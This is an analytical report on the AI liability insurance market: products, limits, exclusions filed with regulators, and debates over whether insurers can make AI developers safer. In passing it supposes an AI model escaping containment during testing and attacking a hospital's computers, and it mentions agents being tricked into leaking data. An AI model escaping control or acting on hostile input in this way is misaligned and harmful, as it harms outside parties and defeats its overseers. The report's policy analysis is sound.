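These clauses are cheap to add and save the policyholder from needing a second insurer, but they apply only to the kinds of loss the policy already covers. For example, a cyber policy that expressly includes AI still won't usually pay for a customer's lung injury.

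| Product | What makes it pay | Highest limit | Who can buy it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re and Mosaic | A model misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | AI vendors that give customers a guarantee | Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment |
| Armilla | AI fails to perform as intended and causes damage | $25 million | Companies that sell or use AI | Hacking and outages, when sold with Chaucer's cyber policy |
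| AIUC | An AI agent causes a loss | $50 million | Mainly vendors whose agents pass its audit | Agents it hasn't audited |
| Testudo | A company's generative AI harms somebody else | About $10 million | Mostly mid-sized and technology companies | The company's own losses |
| Coalition's clauses | An AI-related cyber incident or a deepfake | Set by the cyber policy | Its cyber customers | Money sent to a deepfake fraudster may depend on other wording |
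| AXA XL's clause | Poisoned training data and similar problems | Set by the cyber policy | Cyber customers that develop generative AI | Firms that only use others' models |
| CFC's wording | A loss the policy already covers, now with AI named | Set by each policy | Customers in seven product lines | Anything outside those policies |

Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists the losses that Mosaic leaves to cyber and errors and omissions insurance.

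### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues have tried to map all of this. They compared each of 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security researchers maintain, with 14 products that cover AI, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently marked each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

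Leung and colleagues found a public position for only 461 combinations. Of these, 52.7 percent were covered, 27.5 percent silent and 19.7 percent excluded. But they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they describe the result as an upper limit. The percentages also don't measure how many customers have each kind of policy. ISO's three forms count as only three exclusions, though any American insurer that uses ISO's wording can adopt them. Fenwick observes that insurers are adding exclusions more often than express cover.

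Insurers appear to specialise in different AI risks. Munich Re focuses on models whose accuracy declines, Armilla and the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Hiscox on false output, CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln on intellectual property, Apollo on autonomous systems, and Coalition on deepfakes. If so, a company might need three or four policies to cover its AI.

The study's counts suggest that the specialisation is weaker. It marks AIUC as covering 44 of the 55 threats, Coalition's AI cyber clause 41, Armilla 30 and Testudo 22. Those four products account for more than half of all the "covered" marks. Insurers may emphasise different dangers in their advertising but sell fairly broad policies, which would be better for customers.

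No product claimed to offer affirmative cover for "shadow AI" (employees' use of tools their company hasn't approved), false statements to investors about a company's AI, or the accumulated losses when one developer's model fails at many businesses. Nor did any expressly cover a common design flaw in AI agents, which lets criminals trick an agent into leaking data if it can read private files, read material from strangers and send messages out. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix that flaw before they try to insure against it.

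A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered declining accuracy, which accounted for none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may be covering what they can measure instead of what happens most. But the real mismatch is probably smaller, because a company has little reason to announce that its model is slowly getting worse, whereas a $25 million fraud makes the news.

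### Whether the limits are high enough

A limit of $25 million or $50 million is ample for most businesses, including the hardware shop with its $400,000 claim. But a hospital group whose AI gave the wrong priority to 100 patients could face $100 million in claims if each were worth $1 million. Large companies can combine several insurers' policies, but AgentInsured puts the combined limit at only around $50 million or somewhat more.

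*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by AIUC, GovAI and others, predicts limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, agree on policy wording and study how failures spread. So the company with the highest limit in the table doesn't expect competition alone to produce the cover large businesses need. The report also advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model's developer, at least for now. The private market could fill much of the gap for failures at a single business and still leave losses from developer failures uninsured.

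The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often decline to cover language models because they consider the risks too unpredictable to price. Munich Re, however, says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI. Both can be true if a model's insurability depends on whether somebody can measure its mistakes in a particular job.

### Whether AI will wait twenty years

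In the CSIS paper, Allen objects to the cyber comparison because cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and AI is spreading much faster. If AI insurance takes as long, a business that loses its cover in 2026 may not find good replacement cover until about 2045.

AIUC and its co-authors give another reason to doubt that insurers can repeat what they did with cyber. Insurers normally start with low limits, collect claims data and raise the limits as their estimates improve. But the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, and last year's claims would be a poor guide to next year's.

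The optimists have a good reply to Allen. Cyber insurers had to invent their policies, breach-response teams and ways of judging a customer's security from nothing, but AI insurers can borrow most of these. They can also test a model in advance, as Munich Re does, instead of waiting for years of losses. Trout, who works for AIUC, points out that exclusions also create customers for specialist insurers. In the meantime, some older policies still pay for AI losses. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the example of malpractice insurance for doctors who use AI.

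This reply is more convincing for narrow tools than for the shop's chatbot, which could pass every test and still give one rare answer that leads to an injury. Insurers have covered rare and serious accidents before, but mostly by learning from claims, which take time to accumulate.

### Sales and claims

Sales figures would help show whether the market is growing quickly enough, but sellers publicise their coverage limits and fundraising much more readily than their premiums. AIUC raised $15 million in 2025. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, raised $10 million in October 2026, according to Insurance Business. These sums show that investors expect customers, but not that companies are already buying the cover.

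Lior's *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance* cites a forecast that AI insurance premiums will grow 80 percent a year, reaching about $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. That implies about $140 million in premiums for 2026, or around 1 percent of the cyber insurance market, though actual sales could be well above or below that.

There is even less evidence on claims. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that this kind of performance cover already has a claims history, but gave no numbers. Leung and colleagues found no AI product with published data on how its losses had developed. Armilla and AIUC had then been selling cover for less than two years, which is too short a time to tell whether they charge enough. If worldwide premiums are about $140 million a year, three claims at AIUC's full limit would use them all up.

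## The case that insurance alone will not make AI safer

If insurers sell plenty of AI cover, somebody will pay the customer who breathed chlorine gas, but the hardware shop's chatbot won't necessarily give fewer dangerous answers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers had a similar chance to improve computer security and did little with it. Daniel Schwarcz teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University.

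### What cyber insurers did

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which precautions worked, then give discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers could also change their requirements every year, much faster than government could write rules.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it did little to strengthen security. Insurers mostly judged customers by long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, so they based premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that spent heavily on security might pay the same as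 a careless competitor.

Insurers also had a commercial reason not to examine clients more closely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light, since a client who dislikes an intrusive test can go to another insurer. Shostack + Friends Blog writes, from a policyholder's view, that insurers ask vague questions and check the answers only after a claim, when a mistake may be grounds for refusing to pay. Checking at that point can save the insurer money, but it is too late to prevent the breach.

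Insurers may have made security worse in some ways. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case plaintiffs used the information. That made it harder to learn from the breach. CSIS, summarising the study, adds that insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments and so arguably helped finance the criminals.

This history is good evidence that insurers can sell a product for years without learning which precautions work, but it can't show how secure the insured companies would have been without insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers often required it, but say insurers lacked good evidence about which controls worked best.

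Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because AI systems vary widely and companies can hide most failures. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and may be frequent enough to measure. A chatbot's bad advice is much harder to track.

In a 2025 IBM study they cite, 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. This is more encouraging than they suggest, because insurers could start by requiring such controls. To know how much the controls help, insurers would also need to know how many of the other companies lacked them.

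### Allen's reply

Gregory Allen accepts most of this history and thinks it supports his recommendations. He argues in the CSIS paper that cyber insurers had no tools for seeing inside customers' systems, never pooled their incident data systematically and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. He expects insurers to do better with AI if government helps to build all three at the outset.

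Insurers lacked a strong motive to make AI safer, as well as the knowledge to do it. Suppose an insurer spends $40,000 on testing a vendor's chatbot and getting its faults fixed, which cuts expected claims by $30,000 a year. If the vendor stays for two years, the insurer gains $20,000. If a rival that spent nothing on testing wins the vendor after one year by charging a lower premium, the insurer loses $10,000. Better incident data wouldn't remove that risk. A certificate that the vendor paid for might, if insurers gave certified customers better terms.

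Allen also overstates how far his critics agree with him. He says they reach "the same destination" because they want compulsory incident reporting. But Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require audits and tests, because they believe only rules set in advance will change how companies protect their AI.

Allen's account of cyber insurance is inconsistent. Early in his paper, he says underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. Later, he concedes insurers "priced risk without disciplining it". If the later statement is right, cyber insurance doesn't belong among his examples of insurers regulating an industry well.

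### When insurance reduces harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurers have made some activities safer but not others. He now works for AIUC, which sells AI cover and could benefit if governments relied more on insurers. He did the research before he joined, and AIUC didn't fund it.

Trout compares insurance with liability alone. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it. The room for improvement is greatest where companies were taking too little care to begin with, and Trout looks for reasons why AI developers might be taking too little.

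A developer may be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million. If the developer had to insure the full $10 billion at a price that matched the risk, the safeguard would cut its premium by about $50 million, more than its $30 million cost. If the insurer set the premium by revenue, as cyber insurers did, the safeguard would not lower it.

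Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had treated this as the main problem with AI developers' incentives. In the later paper he tested the idea against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay that much. Many start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter more. But this result depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a loss of that size would bankrupt any developer and its insurer.

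Trout puts more weight on competition. A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but its rivals can copy the results. A serious accident at one company could turn the public against all developers, yet each would prefer that the others pay to prevent one. An insurer that covers all the developers has no stake in which one succeeds, and it gains from safety research that any of them can use.

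He also expects developers to misjudge rare disasters. People tend to ignore very unlikely events, start-up founders are often overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Regulators require insurers to consider such events. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Trout argues that developers neglect these risks, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests there is a problem, but it doesn't show that insurers would solve it.

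### Why the hardware shop gains little

Trout expects insurance to do much less about ordinary accidents that harm a product's own users. If a developer's model often invents facts, customers complain or leave, so the developer already has a strong reason to fix it. Insurers also give small policies little individual attention, because a thorough inspection could cost more than the premium. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more scrutiny.

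The shop's general liability insurer probably would never have tested the shop's chatbot. When the insurer adds an AI exclusion, the shop loses financial protection, but its customers may lose very little safety. If the shop knows about the exclusion, it could even become more careful.

The market gives less protection to people who aren't an AI developer's customers. If an AI model escapes during testing and attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital can't punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere. Trout thinks insurance could help most with large accidents of this kind. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. He reports that it seems to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks but sometimes encourages small, frequent pollution.

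### Specialists, mutuals and captives

Trout finds that specialist insurers tend to prevent losses better than general ones, and that most of the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. If AI developers owned their insurer, they would share the savings from fewer accidents, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But mutuals may form mainly in industries whose members already cooperate well, so their record may overstate how much mutual ownership itself prevents losses.

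An insurer with few or no competitors also has more reason to invest in safety, because it is less likely to lose the customer, and the benefit of that investment, to a rival. Like ransomware payments, kidnap insurance could encourage the crime it covers, but a small group of insurers at Lloyd's has worked to prevent this. Scholars whom Trout cites think the lack of competition helped.

Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but the parent controls it, so it is unlikely to stop the parent from doing something dangerous. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. Trout expects that if the law accepted them, the largest companies would insure themselves and leave smaller developers to find expensive cover elsewhere.

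He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | The version Trout rejects | The version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named risks, such as infrastructure failure or biological harm |
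| Who can sell | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |

He expects the narrow version of his proposal to produce a single specialised insurer. That insurer would probably not be his employer, AIUC, whose highest limit is $50 million, so the proposal doesn't obviously serve AIUC's interests.

A single insurer covering every leading developer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standard of care low, because courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with the normal practice of its industry. Trout recognises this and prefers strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain catastrophes even if no one proved it careless.

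### Trout's answer to the sceptics

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they broadly agree on some basic controls. But scans can also be wrong. According to the Shostack blog, Coalition reported a problem to the blog author's company and accepted a week later that the report was wrong.

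Trout also points out that in 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. They therefore charged enough overall, but high prices and strict exclusions would produce a low figure even if customers had become no safer. Trout attributes the later surge in claims to Covid-19, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so some of it came before the pandemic.

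His best reply is that even crude prices can reduce harm. If a developer's premium rises with its number of users, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly, although it gets no discount for being careful. This answers the claim that crude pricing is useless for safety, but it would do little to reassure Allen, because such pricing works by reducing the use of AI.

### Making developers buy insurance

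According to CSIS, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. He expects insurers' checks to push developers to pay for the necessary safety work.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the case in more detail in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He argues that an insurer has a better reason to be strict than a verifier the developer pays, because the insurer loses money if it approves something dangerous. The insurer could base the premium on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer releases its models. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, so they would have a reason to be open. A major new training run would prompt a fresh assessment.

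The most immediate objection is that a law can require developers to buy insurance without requiring anyone to sell it. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million, so a law requiring $2 billion of cover could stop AI development, which he calls a pyrrhic victory. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

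Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests compulsory catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe happened. This could raise more capital, though somebody would still have to inspect the developer. Insurers may also become more willing to cover AI. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report by Weil and co-authors, expects AI to shrink traditional markets such as car insurance while creating demand to insure AI agents.

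Limits are a harder problem. Suppose the developer in the earlier example bought $2 billion of cover instead of $10 billion. The $30 million safeguard would then cut the developer's premium by about $10 million and its own expected loss by another $5 million. The developer still wouldn't have a financial reason to buy the safeguard, and the insurer would have little reason to insist on it.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer would go bankrupt before it paid for them. But he argues that many precautions against moderate losses, such as protecting a model from theft, containing it during tests and monitoring its agents, should also prevent catastrophic ones. That is plausible for basic security, but less so for expensive safeguards that matter only in the worst cases. Weil would keep public oversight for those, so his position is closer to Schwarcz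 and Wolff's than his enthusiasm for insurance suggests.

Insurers would also have to set prices with little evidence. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and says they can charge more when they are unsure. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have identified but badly with those they haven't imagined. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

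Weil trusts competition to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little will eventually lose money. But when catastrophes are rare, those losses could be decades away, and until then the cheapest insurer would win the most customers. This was much of the trouble with cyber insurance, and it is a good reason to prefer Trout's single specialised insurer if governments make cover compulsory.

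### Who pays for strict liability

Strict liability, which Trout prefers, can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has examined this problem in his work on defective products. Companies pass the price of liability insurance on to their customers. Many of those customers already have health insurance, which can pay for an injury more cheaply because nobody has to sue. Strict liability can therefore make people buy an expensive form of insurance they wouldn't have chosen.

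Suppose strict liability for chatbots adds $6 a year to what each customer pays, and the average customer gets back $3 in extra compensation. Customers lose unless the rule also prevents at least $3 worth of injuries for each of them. It might well prevent that much if it makes vendors test their chatbots properly. But if insurers charge every vendor the same regardless of its precautions, as Schwarcz and Wolff fear, customers could pay more for very little extra safety.

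Geistfeld's argument is weaker when the victim isn't a customer. A hospital that suffers an AI cyberattack has not paid a higher price for the developer's product, so it gains from strict liability as long as the developer or its insurer can pay. Trout's version of strict liability is limited to catastrophes that harm outsiders, so it largely avoids the problem Geistfeld raises, though a strict rule for every chatbot would not.

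### More AI or less harm

Allen describes a virtuous circle in which insurers reward good precautions, losses fall and more companies adopt AI. All these authors would welcome that, but they differ over what to do when safety and adoption conflict. Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, and he treats a slowdown as bad for the country. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, "that is the system working". Schwarcz and Wolff judge insurance by whether it makes AI safer, so a large AI insurance market wouldn't satisfy them if companies were no more careful.

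Suppose the hardware shop makes $5,000 a year from its chatbot but switches it off because an insurer wants $8,000 to cover it. If the chatbot would have caused an average of $7,000 in injuries a year, Weil's reasoning applies and the public is better off without it. If it would have caused only $500, and the insurer charged $8,000 because it feared thousands of chatbots failing together, the public has lost something useful and Allen is right to object.

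The number of businesses using AI falls by one in both cases, so adoption figures can't distinguish them. An exclusion gives the shop even less information about whether its chatbot is dangerous than a high premium would, because the insurer doesn't name a price.

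## How much cover has actually been withdrawn

Nobody knows how many American businesses have lost AI cover. Insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI on a large scale, but no public source shows how often they have used it. RAND's researchers examined insurers' filings and concluded that the largest share of insurers has taken no position on AI. Gregory Allen's evidence in the CSIS paper therefore shows more clearly that insurers are preparing to withdraw cover than that they have already done so.

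### What the filing figures measure

The most quoted figure comes from The Information, which reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that asked, and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Insurers may have sent those states more requests, so the states weren't necessarily more lenient.

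The 80 percent is a share of requests, not policies. To get from approvals to lost cover, one would need to know several other things:

share of policies with an exclusion = share sold by insurers that filed × share of those with state approval × share renewed since approval × share of renewals where the insurer added the exclusion

Suppose the insurers that filed exclusions sell 60 percent of general liability policies, states have approved the exclusions for 80 percent of those policies, and three quarters of the customers have renewed since. If insurers added the exclusion at one renewal in ten, 3.6 percent of all general liability policies would now have it. If they added it at nine in ten, 32.4 percent would. The approval rate is 80 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show how many policies now have the exclusion.

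Even the approval rate is uncertain. Insuraviews' figure is much lower, at about 41 percent, and its data ended two days before The Information's report. Regulators had not yet decided more than half of the filings Insuraviews counted, and they had approved roughly 98 percent of those they had decided. The Information looked at large insurers and Insuraviews at a wider set of filings, which may also explain some of the difference. Both sets of data suggest that regulators seldom refuse these filings.

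CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, mostly using ISO's three forms. A group is a parent company and the insurers it owns. Those that have filed are a minority of American groups, but they include several of the largest, so they could affect many customers if they used the forms.

The number of groups may also exaggerate how many insurers have independently decided that AI is too risky. According to Big "I", seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the generative AI filings that Insuraviews examined, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounted for almost 28 percent. Insuraviews' presenters took this as a sign of ISO's influence rather than of separate decisions. An insurer can easily file a ready-made ISO form, whether or not it has studied the risk.

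AIG has filed an AI exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims will probably increase. An insurer that expects more claims has a reason to get approval early, even if it doesn't plan to use the exclusion yet. In a count of filings, though, AIG would look the same as an insurer that had added the exclusion to every policy.

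Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles these disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that the rise in filings was probably a prelude to insurers using the exclusions. She thought it might take until renewals came in to learn how widely they were being used.

### Where the exclusions would apply

An exclusion also matters less in a policy that rarely pays. Insurers filed about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the policy beneath them. Suppose the hardware shop has a $1 million general liability policy with a $5 million umbrella above it, and only the umbrella excludes AI. The general liability policy would pay all of a $400,000 claim from the customer who breathed chlorine gas. But if the chatbot hurts several people and the claims reach $3 million, the shop has to pay the remaining $2 million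 itself.

Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers to add exclusions to the main policies later. They also expect the wording to split into blanket exclusions and narrower ones that restore cover for AI use the customer discloses and the insurer can audit. If they are right, a count that combines the two will become even less informative.

Filing counts can also miss withdrawn cover. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover by revising standard wording, definitions and application questions, without adding an explicit AI exclusion. For example, a shop might forget about its chatbot and answer "no" when its insurer asks whether it uses AI. After an injury, the insurer could argue that the answer was false and refuse to pay. Surplus lines insurers are also mostly missing from the counts.

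The counts could be wrong in either direction. They probably overstate how much cover has been withdrawn from ordinary general liability policies, because getting a form approved takes little effort and many insurers may not be using the forms yet. They are less reliable for specialist policies for directors and professional firms, where insurers more often write their own terms.

### RAND's three groups

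Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published RAND's study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 September 2026. As Hinton describes it, they examined insurers' filings in SERFF, the electronic system that states use to receive policy forms, together with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws. They divided insurers into three groups:

- **Insurers that exclude AI.** These include W. R. Berkley and the insurers that filed ISO's forms.
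- **Insurers that expressly cover it.** These include Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition, Armilla and AIUC.
- **Insurers that are silent.** This is the largest group.

One insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy. For example, it might exclude AI losses from general liability policies but cover them under cyber insurance.

RAND identified the excluding insurers from their filings but inferred the silent group by elimination, which is a weaker method. An insurer with no AI filing could still use an exclusion in the surplus lines market, and an insurer that has filed an exclusion but never used it is still selling silent policies. The groups therefore reflect what insurers have told regulators, which doesn't always match the policies they have sold.

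RAND also has no data on how many insurers have adopted ISO's AI exclusions. It reports that ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but that figure covers ISO's forms in general and is separate from the 80 percent of requests that states approved. The exclusions already fit the wording of policies that use ISO's forms, so they could spread quickly, but the figure doesn't show that they have.

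A customer whose policy doesn't mention AI may reasonably expect it to pay a claim it would otherwise cover. RAND thinks this silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. The outcome would depend on the policy's old wording, the legal basis of the claim, and exclusions that insurers wrote for other purposes.

In the trade press, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, which fits RAND's findings. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) goes further, reporting that exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. That may well be true, but if most insurers are still silent, "probably aren't covered" is too strong for a claim like the poisoned customer's. It is more accurate for a business that faces a claim for bad financial advice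 and never bought errors and omissions insurance, but that business lacked cover before any insurer excluded AI.

### The claims businesses have faced so far

RAND also examined a database of generative AI lawsuits and another of generative AI incidents. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60 percent) concerned alleged intellectual property violations or the way developers trained their models. Of the 713 incidents, 599 (84 percent) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. The other 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents include most of the events that might worry a general liability insurer.

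The databases differ because many harmful incidents don't lead to a lawsuit. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician is hard to find and may have no money, unlike an AI developer that copied a million books. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that brokers' usual clients, businesses that use AI without building it, barely appear in the data yet.

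This suggests that, so far, the new exclusions have removed protection against claims that few ordinary businesses have faced. The hardware shop wouldn't be sued over training data. If a criminal used a deepfake to trick the shop into sending money, the shop would normally claim under crime or cyber insurance, which ISO's general liability forms don't change.

However, the data are too thin to show that the lost cover has little value. RAND cautions that the incidents in these databases are not fully confirmed. Journalists are also more likely to report a deepfake of a celebrity than a shop's private settlement with an injured customer. And insurance is supposed to pay for events that most customers never experience.

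RAND traced the incidents and lawsuits to six causes: model error, security weaknesses, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud, and bad management. These causes are so different that "AI cover" can't be measured as a single quantity. An insurer could stop covering directors who exaggerate what their AI can do but still cover claims from customers harmed by a chatbot.

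### A table full of exclusions

Allen's most dramatic evidence, which he calls "the visualization of the retreat", is a table from the report by Jia and colleagues for the Geneva Association. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance, giving 112 cells. By Allen's count, 90 cells, or about 80 percent, are marked "Excluded", 9 "Limited" and 13 "Available".

The table can't show that insurers have withdrawn cover, because Jia and colleagues adapted it from a sheet that the broker Aon produced in 2023, more than two years before ISO's exclusions took effect. To show that, Allen would need a similar table from 2026 with fewer cells marked "Available".

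Most of the excluded cells are probably there because different policies normally cover different kinds of claim. The start of this report matched each of a hardware shop's five AI claims with one of five policies. A table of those claims and policies would have 25 cells. If exactly one policy covered each claim, 5 cells would be marked "Available" and 20 "Excluded". Although 80 percent of the cells would be excluded, a shop with all five policies would have cover for every claim.

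If each of the 14 risks in the Aon table were covered by exactly one of the eight types of insurance, 98 of the 112 cells, or 87.5 percent, would be marked as excluded, but there would be no gap in cover. The actual table has 22 cells with full or limited cover, an average of about 1.6 per risk.

An average can hide gaps, because one risk may be covered three times and another not at all. Allen says that some AI risks are excluded under every type of insurance, and those rows are much better evidence of gaps than the total number of cells. But in his own examples of available cover, each risk falls under the type of insurance that normally covers it. General or product liability covers physical injury, cyber covers privacy breaches, and employment practices liability covers discrimination by hiring software. An exclusion in one type of policy doesn't show that insurers are withdrawing cover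 if another type normally covers the risk, just as property insurance, rather than a directors' policy, normally covers a warehouse fire.

The table's label, "Excluded, unless customised contingent liability added", is also less absolute than Allen's summary of it. A business could still negotiate cover, though it may be expensive or unavailable for a small shop.

The table also creates a problem for Allen's wider argument. He says today's blanket policies are generally agreed to cover AI, and that insurers are now removing this cover. If policies had already excluded 80 percent of AI risks in 2023, insurers would have much less cover to remove.

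Some businesses had serious gaps in cover before the new exclusions. Captive.com's *Gallagher Re* reports the reinsurance broker as saying that many deployers lack cover for financial losses, defamation or data disclosure caused by AI output. The broker adds that product liability insurance can pay for physical harm but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. These gaps need attention, but many come from the limits of older policies and can't be counted as cover that insurers have withdrawn since 2025.

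### The estimate that 90 percent is silent

A July 2026 report from a coalition led by AIUC estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. According to CSIS, the report's 37 co-authors came from AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, along with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. They concluded that the risks are "largely unpriced" and that insurers often haven't noticed them, PYMNTS reports.

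No register lists which policies would pay for an AI agent's mistakes, so the share of cover that is silent has to be estimated. This means comparing what insurers might owe under ordinary policies with what they have expressly agreed to cover. Almost any reasonable method would give a high share, because ordinary business insurance brings in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the forecast mentioned earlier implies only about $140 million in AI insurance premiums worldwide for 2026.

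The estimate is sometimes quoted alongside the figures on exclusions, but it leaves out excluded losses because insurers have no exposure to them.

Suppose AI agents could cause businesses $100 million of losses in a year. Insurers would owe $40 million under policies that don't mention AI and $2 million under affirmative policies. Businesses would bear the remaining $58 million. The silent share of insurers' exposure is:

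40 ÷ (40 + 2) = 95 percent

Now suppose insurers exclude half of the losses that had been silently covered. They would owe $20 million under silent policies and still $2 million under affirmative ones:

20 ÷ (20 + 2) = 91 percent

Businesses have lost $20 million of cover, but the silent share has barely changed. The coalition's estimate is therefore good evidence that affirmative insurance for agents is still tiny compared with silent cover, but almost no evidence of how much cover insurers have withdrawn. It suggests how much they could withdraw, since most of what they now owe for agents is under policies they might later change.

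### Allen's working group

Allen's second recommendation is for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to set up a working group on AI exclusions. State commissioners would lead it, with advice from the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, the Commerce Department and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wants it to start before ISO finishes its exclusions for AI agents. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover nationwide, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.

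The recommendation on wording is the easiest to support. Most insurers use the same three ISO forms, so a shared position among state regulators on those forms would deal with most filings at once. States have already objected separately to overly broad wording and missing definitions. It would save them from repeating that work and give insurers clearer notice of what regulators will accept.

Allen suggests the group might protect cover for bodily injury, privacy breaches and employment discrimination. Protecting bodily injury cover would help the hardware shop most, since it would keep the poisoned customer's claim insured. ISO's CG 40 48 already leaves that cover in place, so regulators could encourage insurers to use that form instead of CG 40 47. Protecting employment discrimination cover would take more work, because it falls mainly under policies that ISO's general liability forms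 don't affect.

Insurers would still have to pay for injuries they feel unable to price. Some might charge more or refuse to insure businesses with public chatbots, as Joe Lam of Verisk warned when he defended the exclusions. But that risk seems tolerable for bodily injury, because general liability insurers have long experience of what customers' injuries cost, even if they don't yet know how often chatbots will cause them.

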